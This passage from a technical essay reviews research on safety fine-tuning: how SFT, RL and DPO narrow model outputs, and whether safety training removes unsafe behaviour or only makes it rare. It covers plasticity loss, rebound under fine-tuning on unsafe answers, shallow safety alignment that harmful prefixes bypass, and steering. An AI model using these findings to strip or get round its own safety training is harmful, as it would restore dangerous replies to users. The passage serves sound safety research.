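A team that can write good replies has a much faster method. In the two-behaviour model, SFT on the wanted reply pushes its logit up at rate 1 − p and the other logit down at the same rate, so

dp/dt = 2p(1 − p)²

The equation for RL under the ordinary gradient has p² in place of p, because RL has to wait for the model to sample the wanted reply. Reaching one half from p takes SFT

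½[2 − 1/(1 − p) + ln((1 − p)/p)]

which is about 4 units of time from one in a thousand, compared with 506 for RL. From one in a billion, SFT takes about 11 units and RL about 500 million. Razin and colleagues proved a similar gap for their simplified linear model, in which the time for SFT grows no faster than the logarithm of 1/STD.

DPO also has this advantage if the chosen responses come from outside the model. It weights each training pair by how much the log-probability gap between the chosen and rejected responses has changed since training began, not by how probable the chosen response is. A very rare response therefore gets the same initial weight as a common one.

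RL can take over from SFT once the wanted reply is common enough to appear in the samples used for RL. On NarrativeQA, where the usual ways of encouraging variety had failed, Razin and colleagues got a training reward of 0.10 with RL alone and 0.54 with SFT first. When SFT used only 1% of the labelled examples and 40% of the training steps, RL still reached 96% of the reward it achieved after full SFT. The improvement from RL itself was roughly 5 to 18 times as large with SFT first as without it, depending on the amount of SFT. The models were small, but the result suggests that a safety team may need far fewer written replies before RL than it would need for SFT alone.

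Outside examples resemble migration in plant breeding. If a field has lost a gene variant and 1% of the next generation comes from a field where every plant carries it, the variant's frequency rises from zero to 1%, and selection can then make it more common. But migrants also bring all their other genes, just as outside examples bring their own length, style and way of reasoning, whether or not these suit the model.

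Some recent safety methods also run SFT before RL. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (2025) begins with SFT on 1,000 harmful prompts, using a low learning rate and few epochs to keep the model's replies varied. The example replies do not have to be perfectly safe, as long as they contain ways of reasoning that RL can strengthen. In *SAVeR²* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned higher training rewards at all three points measured during safety RL when SFT came first, but this comparison does not cover behaviour on new requests.

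SFT can also be effective by itself. In *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026), one epoch of SFT on 18,749 examples raised Qwen3-4B's safety rate from 44% to 91% on one benchmark, but made the model less useful. The examples included ordinary tasks as well as refusals, so including harmless requests does not necessarily prevent this loss of usefulness. The model already behaved safely 44% of the time before training, so the experiment shows that SFT can strengthen a common behaviour but does not test whether it can restore a missing one.

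### Hints instead of full answers

Written answers sometimes make poor training examples. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) collected mathematics problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed in all of 128 attempts. A model with a true success rate of up to about 2% could plausibly fail that many times, so some of the solutions were probably rare rather than absent. After RL alone, the model solved 13.6% of the problems on a single attempt. After SFT on complete human solutions, it solved only 2.0%. RL after SFT made almost no more problems solvable than RL alone.

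The human solutions differed too much from the way the model reasons. If SFT ran long enough to fit them closely, the model memorised them and its entropy fell, so RL had little variety in the model's outputs to learn from. Stopping SFT early left the model unable to write reliably in either its own style or the human one.

Qu and colleagues got better results by putting the beginning of a human solution in the prompt and asking the model to continue. For each problem, they looked for the shortest beginning that let the model succeed at least once. They then ran RL on equal numbers of prompts with and without this help, training the model only on text it had written itself. Tested without help, the resulting model solved 15.5% of the problems on a single attempt, compared with 13.6% after ordinary RL. It solved 42.5% in at least one of 16 attempts, compared with 32.9% after ordinary RL.

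Their explanation is that the model often goes back over earlier steps when it continues a solution, so it learns to succeed from earlier points in the problem, which it can also reach without help. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or rephrase the human-written part. It then did better with help but improved less without it.

Other researchers use hints in similar ways. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes a method that adds partial outlines of the reasoning to hard problems and gradually shortens the outlines as the model improves. In *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a second model writes hints for problems where every sampled answer is wrong, and a rule excludes hints that give away the answer.

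A safety team could use an instruction as the hint, such as asking the model to consider what might go wrong. The team could then reward the safe replies and train the model on the same requests with and without the instruction. This would suit a team that can recognise good replies but can't write thousands of them. It would work only if the model still followed such instructions, and the one-sided fine-tuning in Dierking and colleagues' experiments sometimes left models unable to do so.

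*POPE* also tested whether learning spreads from easy problems to hard ones, which matters because the mathematical case against narrowing treats every prompt separately. Adding 256 easy problems to the hard ones lowered the success rate on the hard problems from 13.6% to 8.2%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 2.2%. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which RL mainly improves performance on problems that already earn rewards, and those updates can slow progress on the rest. With hints, the success rate on the hard problems stayed at 14% in both mixtures.

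In a smaller test with one hard problem and one easy one, learning on the hard problem sped up slightly when the easy one was closely related and slowed considerably when it was unrelated. So if a model never warns users about sleeping pills, training it on questions about heart medicine might help it learn to. Training it on a large mixture of requests that it already handles fairly well might slow that learning.

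### When the network is hard to change

Good examples also have less effect if the network has lost plasticity. In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on mathematics for either 2 or 32 epochs and then applied the same RL. The scores below are averages over five mathematics tests and three tests of other knowledge. The last column shows the 32-epoch model after a repair they made before RL.

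| | 2 epochs | 32 epochs | 32 epochs, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy before RL | 0.184 | 0.024 | not reported |
| Average score before RL | 9.1 | 10.0 | 5.4 |
| Average score after RL | 17.0 | 14.9 | 17.5 |
| Gain from RL | 7.9 | 4.9 | 12.1 |

The model with 32 epochs of SFT looked slightly better than the other model before RL but ended up worse. During RL, its gradients were much larger, yet its weights moved less. Liu and colleagues suggest that long SFT had moved the network into a region where small changes in the weights have large effects, which prevented RL from making steady progress. The vanishing gradients in Razin and colleagues' theorem don't explain this result, because the gradients here were large.

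Their repair has two parts. They first averaged the weights of the fine-tuned model with those of the base model:

θ_fused = ½ θ_SFT + ½ θ_base

Next, they found the tokens where fine-tuning had changed the model's uncertainty most, and the neurons that contributed most to its confidence in those tokens. They reset these neurons to their values in the base model. Averaging alone brought the score after RL to 17.0, and resetting the neurons added another half point.

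The experiment shows that over-training can be reversed, but 32 epochs is extreme, and the researchers used no weight decay. The differences were much smaller for Qwen3-8B on tool-use tasks, where the average score after RL was 52.5 for the over-trained model, 53.9 for the repaired one and 53.8 for the moderately trained one.

Averaging the model's weights with the base model's could weaken its safety training, because averaging halves every change that fine-tuning made, including those that taught the model to refuse dangerous requests. This repair cut the model's average score across the eight tests by almost half before RL raised it again. A team could reteach the refusals with written examples, but if it can only score outputs, it would have to rely on RL to recover them. Either way, it would need the base model's weights, which users of commercial models normally do not have.

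Plasticity can also decline during pretraining, long before any safety correction. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained models with 5 million to 314 million parameters (excluding token embeddings) on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens each time. At the end of each cycle, they trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, which was not among the eight, and measured how quickly its errors fell. The larger models at first learned Vietnamese faster from cycle to cycle, but eventually every model began to learn it more slowly.

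Larger models reached this turning point later. The number of 5-billion-token stages before it was roughly

T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ · P^0.83

where P is the number of parameters. Doubling the size of a model therefore delays the decline by about 77%, so a developer who doubles both model size and training data gradually loses ground. The formula predicts a decline after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with one billion parameters and after about 9 trillion for one with seven billion. The second prediction extends the formula to more than twenty times the size of the largest model tested.

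The decline also appeared in three small models trained on all eight languages mixed together, so it does not require abrupt changes in the data. But the effects were small. The 314-million-parameter model's error measure on Vietnamese improved by only about 1.5% before it began to worsen. The models also had to learn a whole language from billions of tokens, while a safety correction needs much less new material. Scale alone probably will not prevent plasticity loss, but these results give a safety team little reason to expect its next correction to fail.

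Narrowing a model's outputs does not necessarily slow its later learning. In *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, Schulz (2026) trained pairs of identical copies of a small Qwen model on a game with four possible answers. One copy received rewards that depended on its own answers, and it came to give the rewarded answer in 99% of rounds. The other copy received the same rewards at the same times regardless of what it answered, and its answers remained more varied. When both copies then learned a new task, the narrower copy learned faster in all eight pairs.

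This advantage persisted in a second experiment, where Schulz trained both copies on the same fixed sequence of answers with the same number of rewards. The copy whose rewards depended on the answers learned the next task faster in all 16 pairs. The models were small and the games artificial, but the result shows that plasticity can differ even when output diversity does not. It also raises the possibility that an unreliable scorer makes a model slower to correct later, which would matter most to a team that depends on scoring.

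Test scores did not predict which copy would learn faster. In the first experiment, the faster learner started with the lower score on two of the four versions of the new task. Schulz therefore recommends a short trial of further training, or a forecast from the model's weights.

A team that can write examples can use a small SFT trial to find out why a correction has stalled. If SFT quickly makes the wanted reply common on unseen requests but RL from the original model makes no progress, the model probably lacked coverage. If SFT is also unusually slow, the network may have lost plasticity. A team that can only score outputs sees a flat reward in both cases, but it can check whether its samples ever contain the wanted reply. If they do and the reward still does not rise, more sampling is unlikely to help.

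## Does narrowing remove unwanted behaviour or only make it rare?

A reply that never appears in samples, whether wanted or unwanted, may still have a small probability. The case for narrowing is strongest if it removes unwanted behaviour permanently. If narrowing only makes the behaviour rare, an unusual prompt or later training may bring it back.

### Why the probability never reaches zero

The softmax makes each token's probability proportional to e^z, where z is the token's logit. Since e^z is positive for every finite z, no token ever gets exactly zero, and neither does a whole reply. (Developers often have the software discard the least likely tokens before it draws one, which does create zeros. But that is a setting outside the model, and a token discarded after one prompt may be likely after another.)

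Training also loses force as a behaviour becomes rarer. In the two-behaviour model, let q be the probability of the unwanted reply. SFT on the wanted reply then gives

dq/dt = −2q²(1 − q)

When q is small, 1/q grows by about 2 per unit of time. So q takes about 450 units to fall from 1% to 0.1%, and about 4,500 more to fall to 0.01%. RL under the ordinary gradient slows down in the same way.

These probabilities are all for a single prompt. Training changes the logits on the prompts in its data and affects other prompts only through shared weights, so its effect can be uneven across prompts. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took many requests for dangerous information and estimated, for each one, the chance that a single answer would contain it. Many requests had a small but non-zero chance, and much of the risk often came from the few requests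 with the highest chances. The highest chance also grew predictably with the number of requests. When they forecast the risk among 90,000 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of the forecasts for misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value.

If an unwanted behaviour appears once in a million samples, a test of 10,000 samples has only about a 1% chance of revealing it. Finding nothing in a test of that size is therefore very weak evidence that the behaviour is gone.

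### Resistance and rebound

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) make the best-known argument that safety training leaves the old behaviour in place, in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. They call a fine-tuned model's tendency to return to its pretraining behaviour *elasticity*, and divide it into two effects. *Resistance* means that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution. *Rebound* includes the stronger claim that the more thoroughly developers have aligned a model, the faster it reverts when they train it in the opposite direction.

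Ji and colleagues treat a language model as a tool for compressing text. A text with probability p can be encoded in about −log₂ p bits, so learning to predict text is equivalent to learning to compress it. Suppose one model compresses three datasets together: a very large one from pretraining, a small one from safety training, and an even smaller one of new text. As the new dataset grows, the model compresses both older datasets less well. Ji and colleagues prove that compression of the safety data worsens faster than compression of the pretraining data, by a factor on the order of the ratio of their sizes. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, compression of the safety data worsens roughly 10,000 times as fast. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further.

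The theorem fits real training only loosely. It describes a model that has learned all three datasets at once, each weighted by its size. Developers train on datasets one after another, and the latest examples influence a model far more than their share of the data would suggest. Otherwise a few thousand safety examples could hardly have changed a model pretrained on trillions of tokens. The proof also assumes a particular statistical distribution for the data, so the experiments are stronger evidence than the theorem.

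To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models and saved each one at three points along the way. They then trained earlier versions on later versions' answers, and later versions on earlier versions' answers. Training later versions on earlier answers gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, which covered three datasets. The gap ranged from substantial (0.167 against 0.235) to negligible (0.1719 against 0.1721). But the loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are, and the comparison does not separate this from how hard the model is to change.

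To test for rebound, the researchers trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 safe answers, then on between 100 and 2,000 unsafe ones. They did the same with positive and then negative film reviews. Models trained on more safe or positive examples started with better scores, but further training on unsafe or negative ones made their scores fall faster and end lower. Scores dropped steeply at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was steeper in larger Qwen models and in versions of TinyLlama with more pretraining.

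This weakens the case for narrowing. If safety training had removed the unsafe answers, more safety training should have made them return more slowly.

### Narrowness or distance from pretraining?

Ji and colleagues attribute rebound to a model's distance from its pretrained state. They argue that more thorough alignment moves the model further from that state, so the pull back is stronger. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) gives the same interpretation. But training on 10,000 safe answers instead of 1,000 probably also makes a model's answers more uniform. The experiment did not measure the diversity of answers, so it cannot separate the effect of uniformity from that of distance.

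Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, came closer to separating them. They created four sets of safe answers to the 330 harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark. The narrowest set repeated one refusal sentence, and the next used ten. The third contained safe answers from Qwen3-8B, and the broadest contained the same answers rewritten in ten styles, such as witty, poetic or technical. Huang, Chen and Dong trained Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on each set, then on either unsafe answers or instructions unrelated to safety.

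Models trained on broader sets were safer after the first stage. In the second stage, models trained on narrower sets lost their safety faster, even when the researchers compared models with the same safety rate. This happened with both the unrelated instructions and the unsafe answers.

Their theory explains why variety in wording might help. SFT raises the logits of the tokens in its examples and lowers every token's logit in proportion to that token's current probability. The simplest version of the theory ignores differences between prompts. Suppose a model refuses 90% of the time, always with the same token, and complies 10% of the time, always with another. Training on unrelated text then lowers the refusing token's logit by 0.9 and the complying token's by 0.1, in units of the step size, so refusal loses 0.8 relative to compliance. If the model instead spreads its refusals evenly over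 ten tokens, each has a probability of 9% and its logit falls by only 0.09. That is close to the complying token's drop, so refusal hardly changes relative to compliance. The general formula contains the sum of the squared probabilities of the different refusals, given that the model refuses. This sum is 1 for a single refusal and 0.1 for ten equally likely ones.

So narrowness probably contributes to rebound, but the experiment does not rule out distance from the pretrained state as a cause. A model that answers every harmful request with one fixed sentence is also very far from that state, and matching models by safety rate does not control for this distance. The Qwen answers also differed from the fixed refusals in content and length, and the researchers trained and tested the models on the same requests. Huang and colleagues describe the results only as consistent with their theory, because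 they could not directly measure the forces it describes.

Two models can refuse equally often but differ in how long the refusals last. Variety among *safe* answers helps refusals last, but total entropy does not distinguish it from variety among unsafe answers. Rebound also works in both directions. Models trained to give bad advice quickly returned to normal when the researchers trained them on good advice.

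### Safety in the first few tokens

Safety training can also make an unsafe reply very improbable while leaving the probabilities of most of its tokens unchanged. Suppose training makes the first token of an unsafe reply a million times less likely in one model and changes nothing after it. In a second model, training halves the probability of each of the first 20 tokens. Both models are then about a million times less likely to write the whole reply. But if the first five tokens appear, the first model continues as it would have before safety training, while the second is still about 33,000 times less likely than before to write the rest. A developer who only samples complete replies would see no difference.

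Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that real models resemble the first of these, which they call *shallow safety alignment*. Aligned versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B differed from their base models much more in the probabilities they gave to the first few tokens of a harmful answer than in those they gave to later tokens.

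They also tested the base version of Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the HEx-PHI requests. When the researchers made its answers begin with "I cannot", the figure dropped to 16.4%, and with "I apologize, but I cannot" to 2.1%. Pretraining had already taught the model how to continue a refusal, so safety training could get most of its effect by making the model start one.

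The training method helps explain why the change stops there. People who write SFT examples do not normally begin a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. In RL, the model learns from its own replies, so once it nearly always opens with a refusal, the later parts of unsafe replies rarely appear and so are rarely penalised. RL cannot strengthen good replies or weaken bad ones that never appear. Early success in suppressing a behaviour can therefore keep later training from correcting the rest of it.

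*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adds an explanation based on update size. SFT pushes a token's logit harder the less probable the token is, so the first word of a refusal, at a probability of 5%, gets a push of 0.95, while a later word that the base model already gives 99%, because the refusal is under way, gets only 0.01. The paper proves that if the base model gives every later token a probability above 1 − ε, the gradient of the probabilities at those positions is at most C√(2ε), where C limits how sensitive the logits are to the weights.

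In their measurements on two Llama models, however, the later probabilities levelled off at around one half. A push of 0.5 is weaker than one of 0.95 but still substantial, so small updates probably explain only part of the pattern. The lack of training on replies that have already gone wrong may matter more. The same study found that a reply can turn harmful even after a long refusal.

### Can safety training reach further?

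Safety training can affect more than the start of a reply. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the aligned Llama-2-7B on 256 sets of examples in which an answer could begin with up to 100 harmful tokens before changing to a refusal. They mixed in ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general ability. Given replies that had started harmfully, the original model continued harmfully in 42 to 57% of cases and the retrained model in 3 to 5%. Scores on general tests changed little. But fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo the safety training, so the retraining had suppressed the harmful behaviour more deeply without removing it.

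Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, tried to find what safety training leaves unfinished. At each position in a reply, they counted the tokens that the base model gave a higher probability than the aligned model did. There were more of these tokens after harmful requests than after harmless ones. Near the start of a reply the counts were about 45 and 30, and later on they were about 35 and 25. Most of the tokens were punctuation, formatting and common words.

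The base model favours these tokens more than the safety-trained model does, which means safety training has already made them less likely. The researchers' interpretation, that the tokens mark incomplete learning, does not follow from this definition. Their intervention is easier to interpret because it made the same tokens even less likely at every position, continuing the change that training had begun. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, this reduced the rate of harmful replies from 47.5% to 0.2%.

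They then built a similar penalty into training. In a harder test, harmful replies fell from 96% to 16% for Qwen3-8B and from 90% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 86% to 44% for Qwen-2.5-7B. General ability stayed about the same. The 44% remaining in Qwen-2.5-7B shows that a method can affect later positions without making them safe.

Another design has the model assess a request before it decides how to answer. In *ShallowDefend* (2026), this training spread the changes in probability across the assessment, with the largest changes near the decision. Changing the decision also changed whether the reply was safe. Findings about Llama-2 may therefore not apply to models that reason about a request first, although their safety then depends on the assessment.

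### When bad data made correction easier

If safety training mostly suppresses what pretraining taught, a natural response is to filter the pretraining data, which works well for dangerous knowledge. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the opposite idea for offensive language. A model trained on more of it may represent it more distinctly, which could make it easier to suppress.

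A network usually has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so some features must share directions. Pushing the network along one direction then disturbs every other feature that lies partly along it. In a toy network with 12 features and four dimensions, Li and colleagues measured a feature's entanglement as its largest absolute cosine similarity with any other feature. A rare feature was more entangled than the rest, but its entanglement fell as they added more examples of it.

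They next pretrained versions of Olmo-1B, a model with about one billion parameters. The training data for every version contained the same amount of clean web text, plus enough posts from the forum 4chan to make up 0, 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25% of the total. They trained each version twice. To measure how well the models represented toxicity, they trained linear classifiers to recognise toxic text from the activity of each attention head (a small component of the network). The classifiers' average accuracy was about one percentage point higher for the model with 25% toxic data than for the clean one, and the toxic model had more heads whose classifiers were especially accurate.

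The main correction method was *steering*, which shifts the activity of selected heads while the model writes, without changing the weights. Here, 30 heads were steered away from toxicity. The table shows toxicity from 0 to 100 on ToxiGen, a set of prompts about demographic groups. Loss measures errors in predicting ordinary text. Lower is better in every column.

| Correction | Toxicity, clean data | Toxicity, 10% toxic data | Loss, clean data | Loss, 10% toxic data |
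|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| SFT | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

The model with 10% toxic data was more toxic than the clean model before correction, but less toxic under every correction. Strong steering damaged it more than it did the clean model, but weak steering was enough. With weak steering, it was less toxic and had a lower loss than the clean model with medium steering. This comparison also held, narrowly, on a second set of prompts.

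Steered models were least toxic when 10% of their training data was toxic. Above that share, their toxicity rose again but stayed below that of the steered model trained only on clean data. Li and colleagues advise developers to find the best share by experiment.

The evidence on retraining is weaker. SFT brought the two models to nearly the same level, with the toxic model falling 12 points and the other falling two. The toxic model did clearly better under DPO, falling 22 points while the other fell less than three. The models were small, and the study covered only one trait. Adding forum posts also gave the toxic versions more text and more varied language, which may explain some of the benefit. Nobody tested whether the corrected models stayed corrected under further training.

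A model does not always need to know bad material well before developers can correct it. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that developers could still align models on medical topics after removing medical text from pretraining. Tice and colleagues, however, found that training on documents about misbehaving AI systems led to better behaviour after post-training. Whether exposure to bad material helps may depend on the trait and on the method of correction.

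### Variety in outputs and variety in representations

These results make more sense if we separate variety in what a model writes from variety in what it represents. Output variety is the spread of probability over possible replies. Represented variety is the range of distinctions in the model's internal activity, such as the distinction between a rude reply and a blunt but polite one. Strong steering narrowed the outputs of the model trained with toxic data, so that it almost never wrote toxic text, but the steering was so effective because the model represented toxicity well.

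In Dierking and colleagues' Llama models, the ability to distinguish values also changed separately from the variety of outputs. After one-sided training, some models could hardly recognise the opposing value. A brief repair restored that ability, but their default answers stayed mostly one-sided.

A developer can therefore narrow a model's answers and may still be able to correct them later if the model still distinguishes wanted from unwanted behaviour. However, long training on narrow data can also weaken such distinctions, as it seems to have done in Dierking and colleagues' experiments.

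A representation that lets a developer steer a model away from toxicity could also let someone else steer it toward toxicity, and a model can often learn to produce what it can recognise. Removing the representation would make the behaviour harder to restore, but it could also leave the model unable to recognise the behaviour in a user's message or in its own draft. Suppressing the behaviour while keeping a clear representation of it may be the better choice for offensive language, because a model needs to recognise abuse in order to avoid it, but on balance removal is better for instructions on making a weapon.

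### What would show that a behaviour is gone

Not seeing a behaviour in a model's samples is weak evidence that narrowing has removed it. To conclude with 95% confidence that a behaviour has a rate below one in a billion on a given prompt, a developer would need about three billion samples without a single case. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes a more efficient method. It alters a copy of the model to produce the behaviour more often, then corrects for the alteration by weighting each of the copy's samples by p(y)/q(y), the sample's probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. For one group of events with rates between one in ten million and one in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even counting the work of altering the copy.

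The estimates can still be wrong if the copy finds only some of the ways the behaviour can occur. Each estimate also covers only one prompt, and the experiments used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters.

Failing to bring out a behaviour is also not strong evidence that it has been removed, because the methods for bringing it out are limited. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared methods of making a model show a rare behaviour more often. Methods based on prompts or steering stopped improving even with more computing power, and training-based methods could go further only with an impractical amount of it.

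A better test is how easily the behaviour comes back. Huang and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B on safe answers, then on unsafe ones until its safety rate returned to its starting level. In one run with the longest safety training, the model still gave each token of the original safe answers a typical probability of about 35%, compared with 25% before any safety training. Models with longer safety training also relearned safe behaviour faster. Safety training had left a trace that the safety rate didn't show, and an unwanted behaviour could leave a similar trace after it disappears from test results.

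Testing whether a correction removed a behaviour requires a comparison model that never learned it. Developers would give both models the same further training, including harmless text on related subjects, and measure how much each needs before the behaviour appears. If the corrected model relearns the behaviour as slowly as the comparison model learns it, little of the original learning can be left. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did far better on this kind of test than models with safeguards added after pretraining. In the medical experiment, filtering individual tokens increased the computing power the largest models needed to learn the subject by a factor of about 7,000.

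The test works best for knowledge, which takes a lot of text to acquire. It works less well for a tendency such as flattery, because a model that has never flattered can still praise and agree, and could probably learn to flatter from a few examples. The corrected model and the comparison model would then both learn quickly, and the test could not distinguish them. For many of the behaviours that safety training targets, complete removal may be impossible in a model that is still useful, and the more practical measure is how much further training, or how unusual a prompt, is needed to restore the behaviour.

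## What this means for repeated rounds of safety fine-tuning

Developers usually correct a model more than once, and each round starts with whatever variation in outputs the earlier rounds left. Losses of variation that do little harm in one round can add up until later rounds barely change the model's behavior.

### Keeping the better half, four times

Suppose a developer wants to make an assistant more cautious, and the caution of its answers initially follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. In each round, the developer draws a large number of answers and trains the model on the more cautious half. The caution of the retrained model's answers again follows a normal distribution, with the same mean and standard deviation as that half.

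This is an idealised form of rejection sampling. Computer scientists know the same procedure as a search method, the estimation-of-distribution algorithm. Pošík, in *Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms. Continuous Domain*, gives the formulas for keeping the best fraction τ:

new mean = old mean + d · (old standard deviation), where d = φ(Φ⁻¹(τ))/τ

new variance = c · (old variance), where c = 1 + d · Φ⁻¹(1 − τ) − d²

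Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point with a fraction τ of the curve to its left. For τ = ½ that point is 0, so d = 2 × 0.399 = 0.798 and c = 1 − 0.798² = 0.363. The first round moves the mean by 0.798 standard deviations and shrinks the standard deviation to √0.363 = 0.603 of its original size. Each later round moves the mean by 0.798 of the current standard deviation, then shrinks it by the same factor. The steps form a geometric series, so the mean can never move more than 0.798/(1 − 0.603) = 2.01 original standard deviations in total.

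| Round | Step | Mean afterwards | Standard deviation afterwards | Most that opposite selection could recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.21 |
| 2 | 0.48 | 1.28 | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.57 | 0.22 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.17 | 1.74 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

Suppose the developer discovers after the fourth round that the assistant refuses harmless questions, and starts keeping the less cautious half instead. The same limit applies in this direction, so the mean can move back by at most 2.01 times the current standard deviation. That is only 0.27, from 1.74 to 1.48, no matter how many rounds the developer runs. The developer could still have undone the whole change after one round, but not after two.

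Grahl, Minner and Rothlauf show in *An Analysis of Iterated Density Estimation and Sampling in the UMDAc Algorithm* that this ceiling, which breeders call a selection limit, depends only on the share of candidates kept, as long as a higher trait value always scores better. Stricter selection moves the mean further and makes the change harder to reverse. For example, keeping the top 10% moves the mean by 1.76 in the first round and by up to 2.98 in total, but after four such rounds, opposite selection could move it back by only 0.09.

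### What the calculation leaves out

The calculation assumes a single trait, perfect scoring, unlimited samples and no new variation. It also assumes that the developer discards the lower half and refits a bell curve, and the result depends heavily on this assumption. Idealized RL with a penalty of strength β instead multiplies each answer's probability by a factor proportional to exp(r/β), where r is the reward. If the reward equals the caution score, this shifts a normal distribution by variance/β and leaves its spread unchanged, so progress never runs out. Real RL uses a finite number of samples, and most safety scores have a maximum, so it will slow down too. Still, the ceiling of 2.01 describes rejection sampling much better than RL.

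Retraining a model on a small sample of its own answers can reduce their variety even if nobody selects which answers to keep. Suppose a model gives one of two replies to a prompt, with probabilities p and 1 − p, and each round the developer retrains it on n of its own answers so that it reproduces their proportions exactly. On average, the variance p(1 − p) is multiplied by 1 − 1/n each round, so with ten answers per prompt, it falls by 34% after four rounds. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) similarly proves that repeated training on a language model's own samples lowers its expected entropy, under a condition on how entropy curves as the weights change.

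When several replies are equally good, ordinary gradient training favours those that were more common at the start. *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) shows the same for STaR, which, like rejection sampling, fine-tunes a model on its own correct solutions. In this analysis, GRPO treats correct solutions equally but does nothing to stop random drift between them.

Fresh examples let opposite selection undo much more of the earlier change. Suppose that after the fourth round, 10% of the training answers come from the original model. The mean falls from 1.74 to 1.57, but the standard deviation rises from 0.13 to 0.62, mostly because the two groups of answers are far apart. If the model again fits a bell curve to the mixture, opposite selection can now recover 1.25 instead of 0.27. The developer immediately loses a tenth of the progress so far, whether or not the correction later proves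 wrong.

The developer could also widen the distribution after each round. Multiplying the standard deviation by 1.66 would restore its original size, and the mean would then move by 0.80 every round. Near the target, however, extra spread only scatters answers around it. The method in *The Correlation-Triggered Adaptive Variance Scaling IDEA* (Grahl, Bosman and Rothlauf, 2006) therefore widens the distribution only when a statistical check suggests that the search is still far from its goal.

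### Preference pairs that grow alike

Preference training loses its signal in a similar way if both answers in a pair come from the current model. In self-rewarding training, a model writes several answers to each prompt, scores them itself, and trains on the best and worst with DPO. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four rounds of this on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model, using 5,000 prompts per round and seven answers per prompt. The score gap between chosen and rejected answers, as measured by a separate model, shrank to a ninth of its original size.

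For a normal distribution, the gap between the best and worst of seven answers averages 2.7 standard deviations, so a ninefold fall in the gap implies a ninefold fall in the spread. Four rounds of keeping the better half shrink the spread by a factor of 7.6, which is roughly similar. The agreement may be partly luck, because scores were capped at five points and the gap would also shrink if both answers approached the cap.

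The DPO update for one pair is proportional to

w · [∇log π(chosen) − ∇log π(rejected)]

where w is a weight between 0 and 1. Each gradient is the change in the model's weights that would raise the probability of that answer fastest. If the two answers are nearly the same, the gradients nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the model's internal representations of the two answers. The constant can differ from pair to pair, so the proof does not say how soon training will stall.

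The remedy was to keep using the original model's answers. The simpler version took the rejected answer from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst. The table shows how often each version's answers beat GPT-4 Preview's on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test of general helpfulness.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
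| Both answers from the current model | 6.0% | 11.0% | 15.7% | 17.1% | 19.7% |
| Rejected answers mostly from the original model | 6.0% | 11.6% | 19.7% | 27.2% | 29.1% |

Ordinary self-rewarding gained almost ten points in its first two rounds and four in the next two. On two other tests, its score fell slightly in the fourth round. Longer answers explain part of the second version's advantage, but it still led 25.7% to 19.9% when adjusted for length. The main experiments did not measure safety.

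The *Bielik 11B v2 Technical Report* (2025), on a Polish language model, warns that when the preferred and rejected answers in a pair barely differ, DPO may lower the probability of both. Bielik's developers used a reward model to select pairs with a clear enough difference, and added a penalty for making preferred answers less likely.

Information from outside the model can restart progress. In *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), three rounds of DPO on a small model's own judgements raised its accuracy on logic puzzles from 31.0% to 44.1%. Using correct labels instead raised it to 46.6% in a single round, and adding a round with correct labels after the self-training raised it to about 53%.

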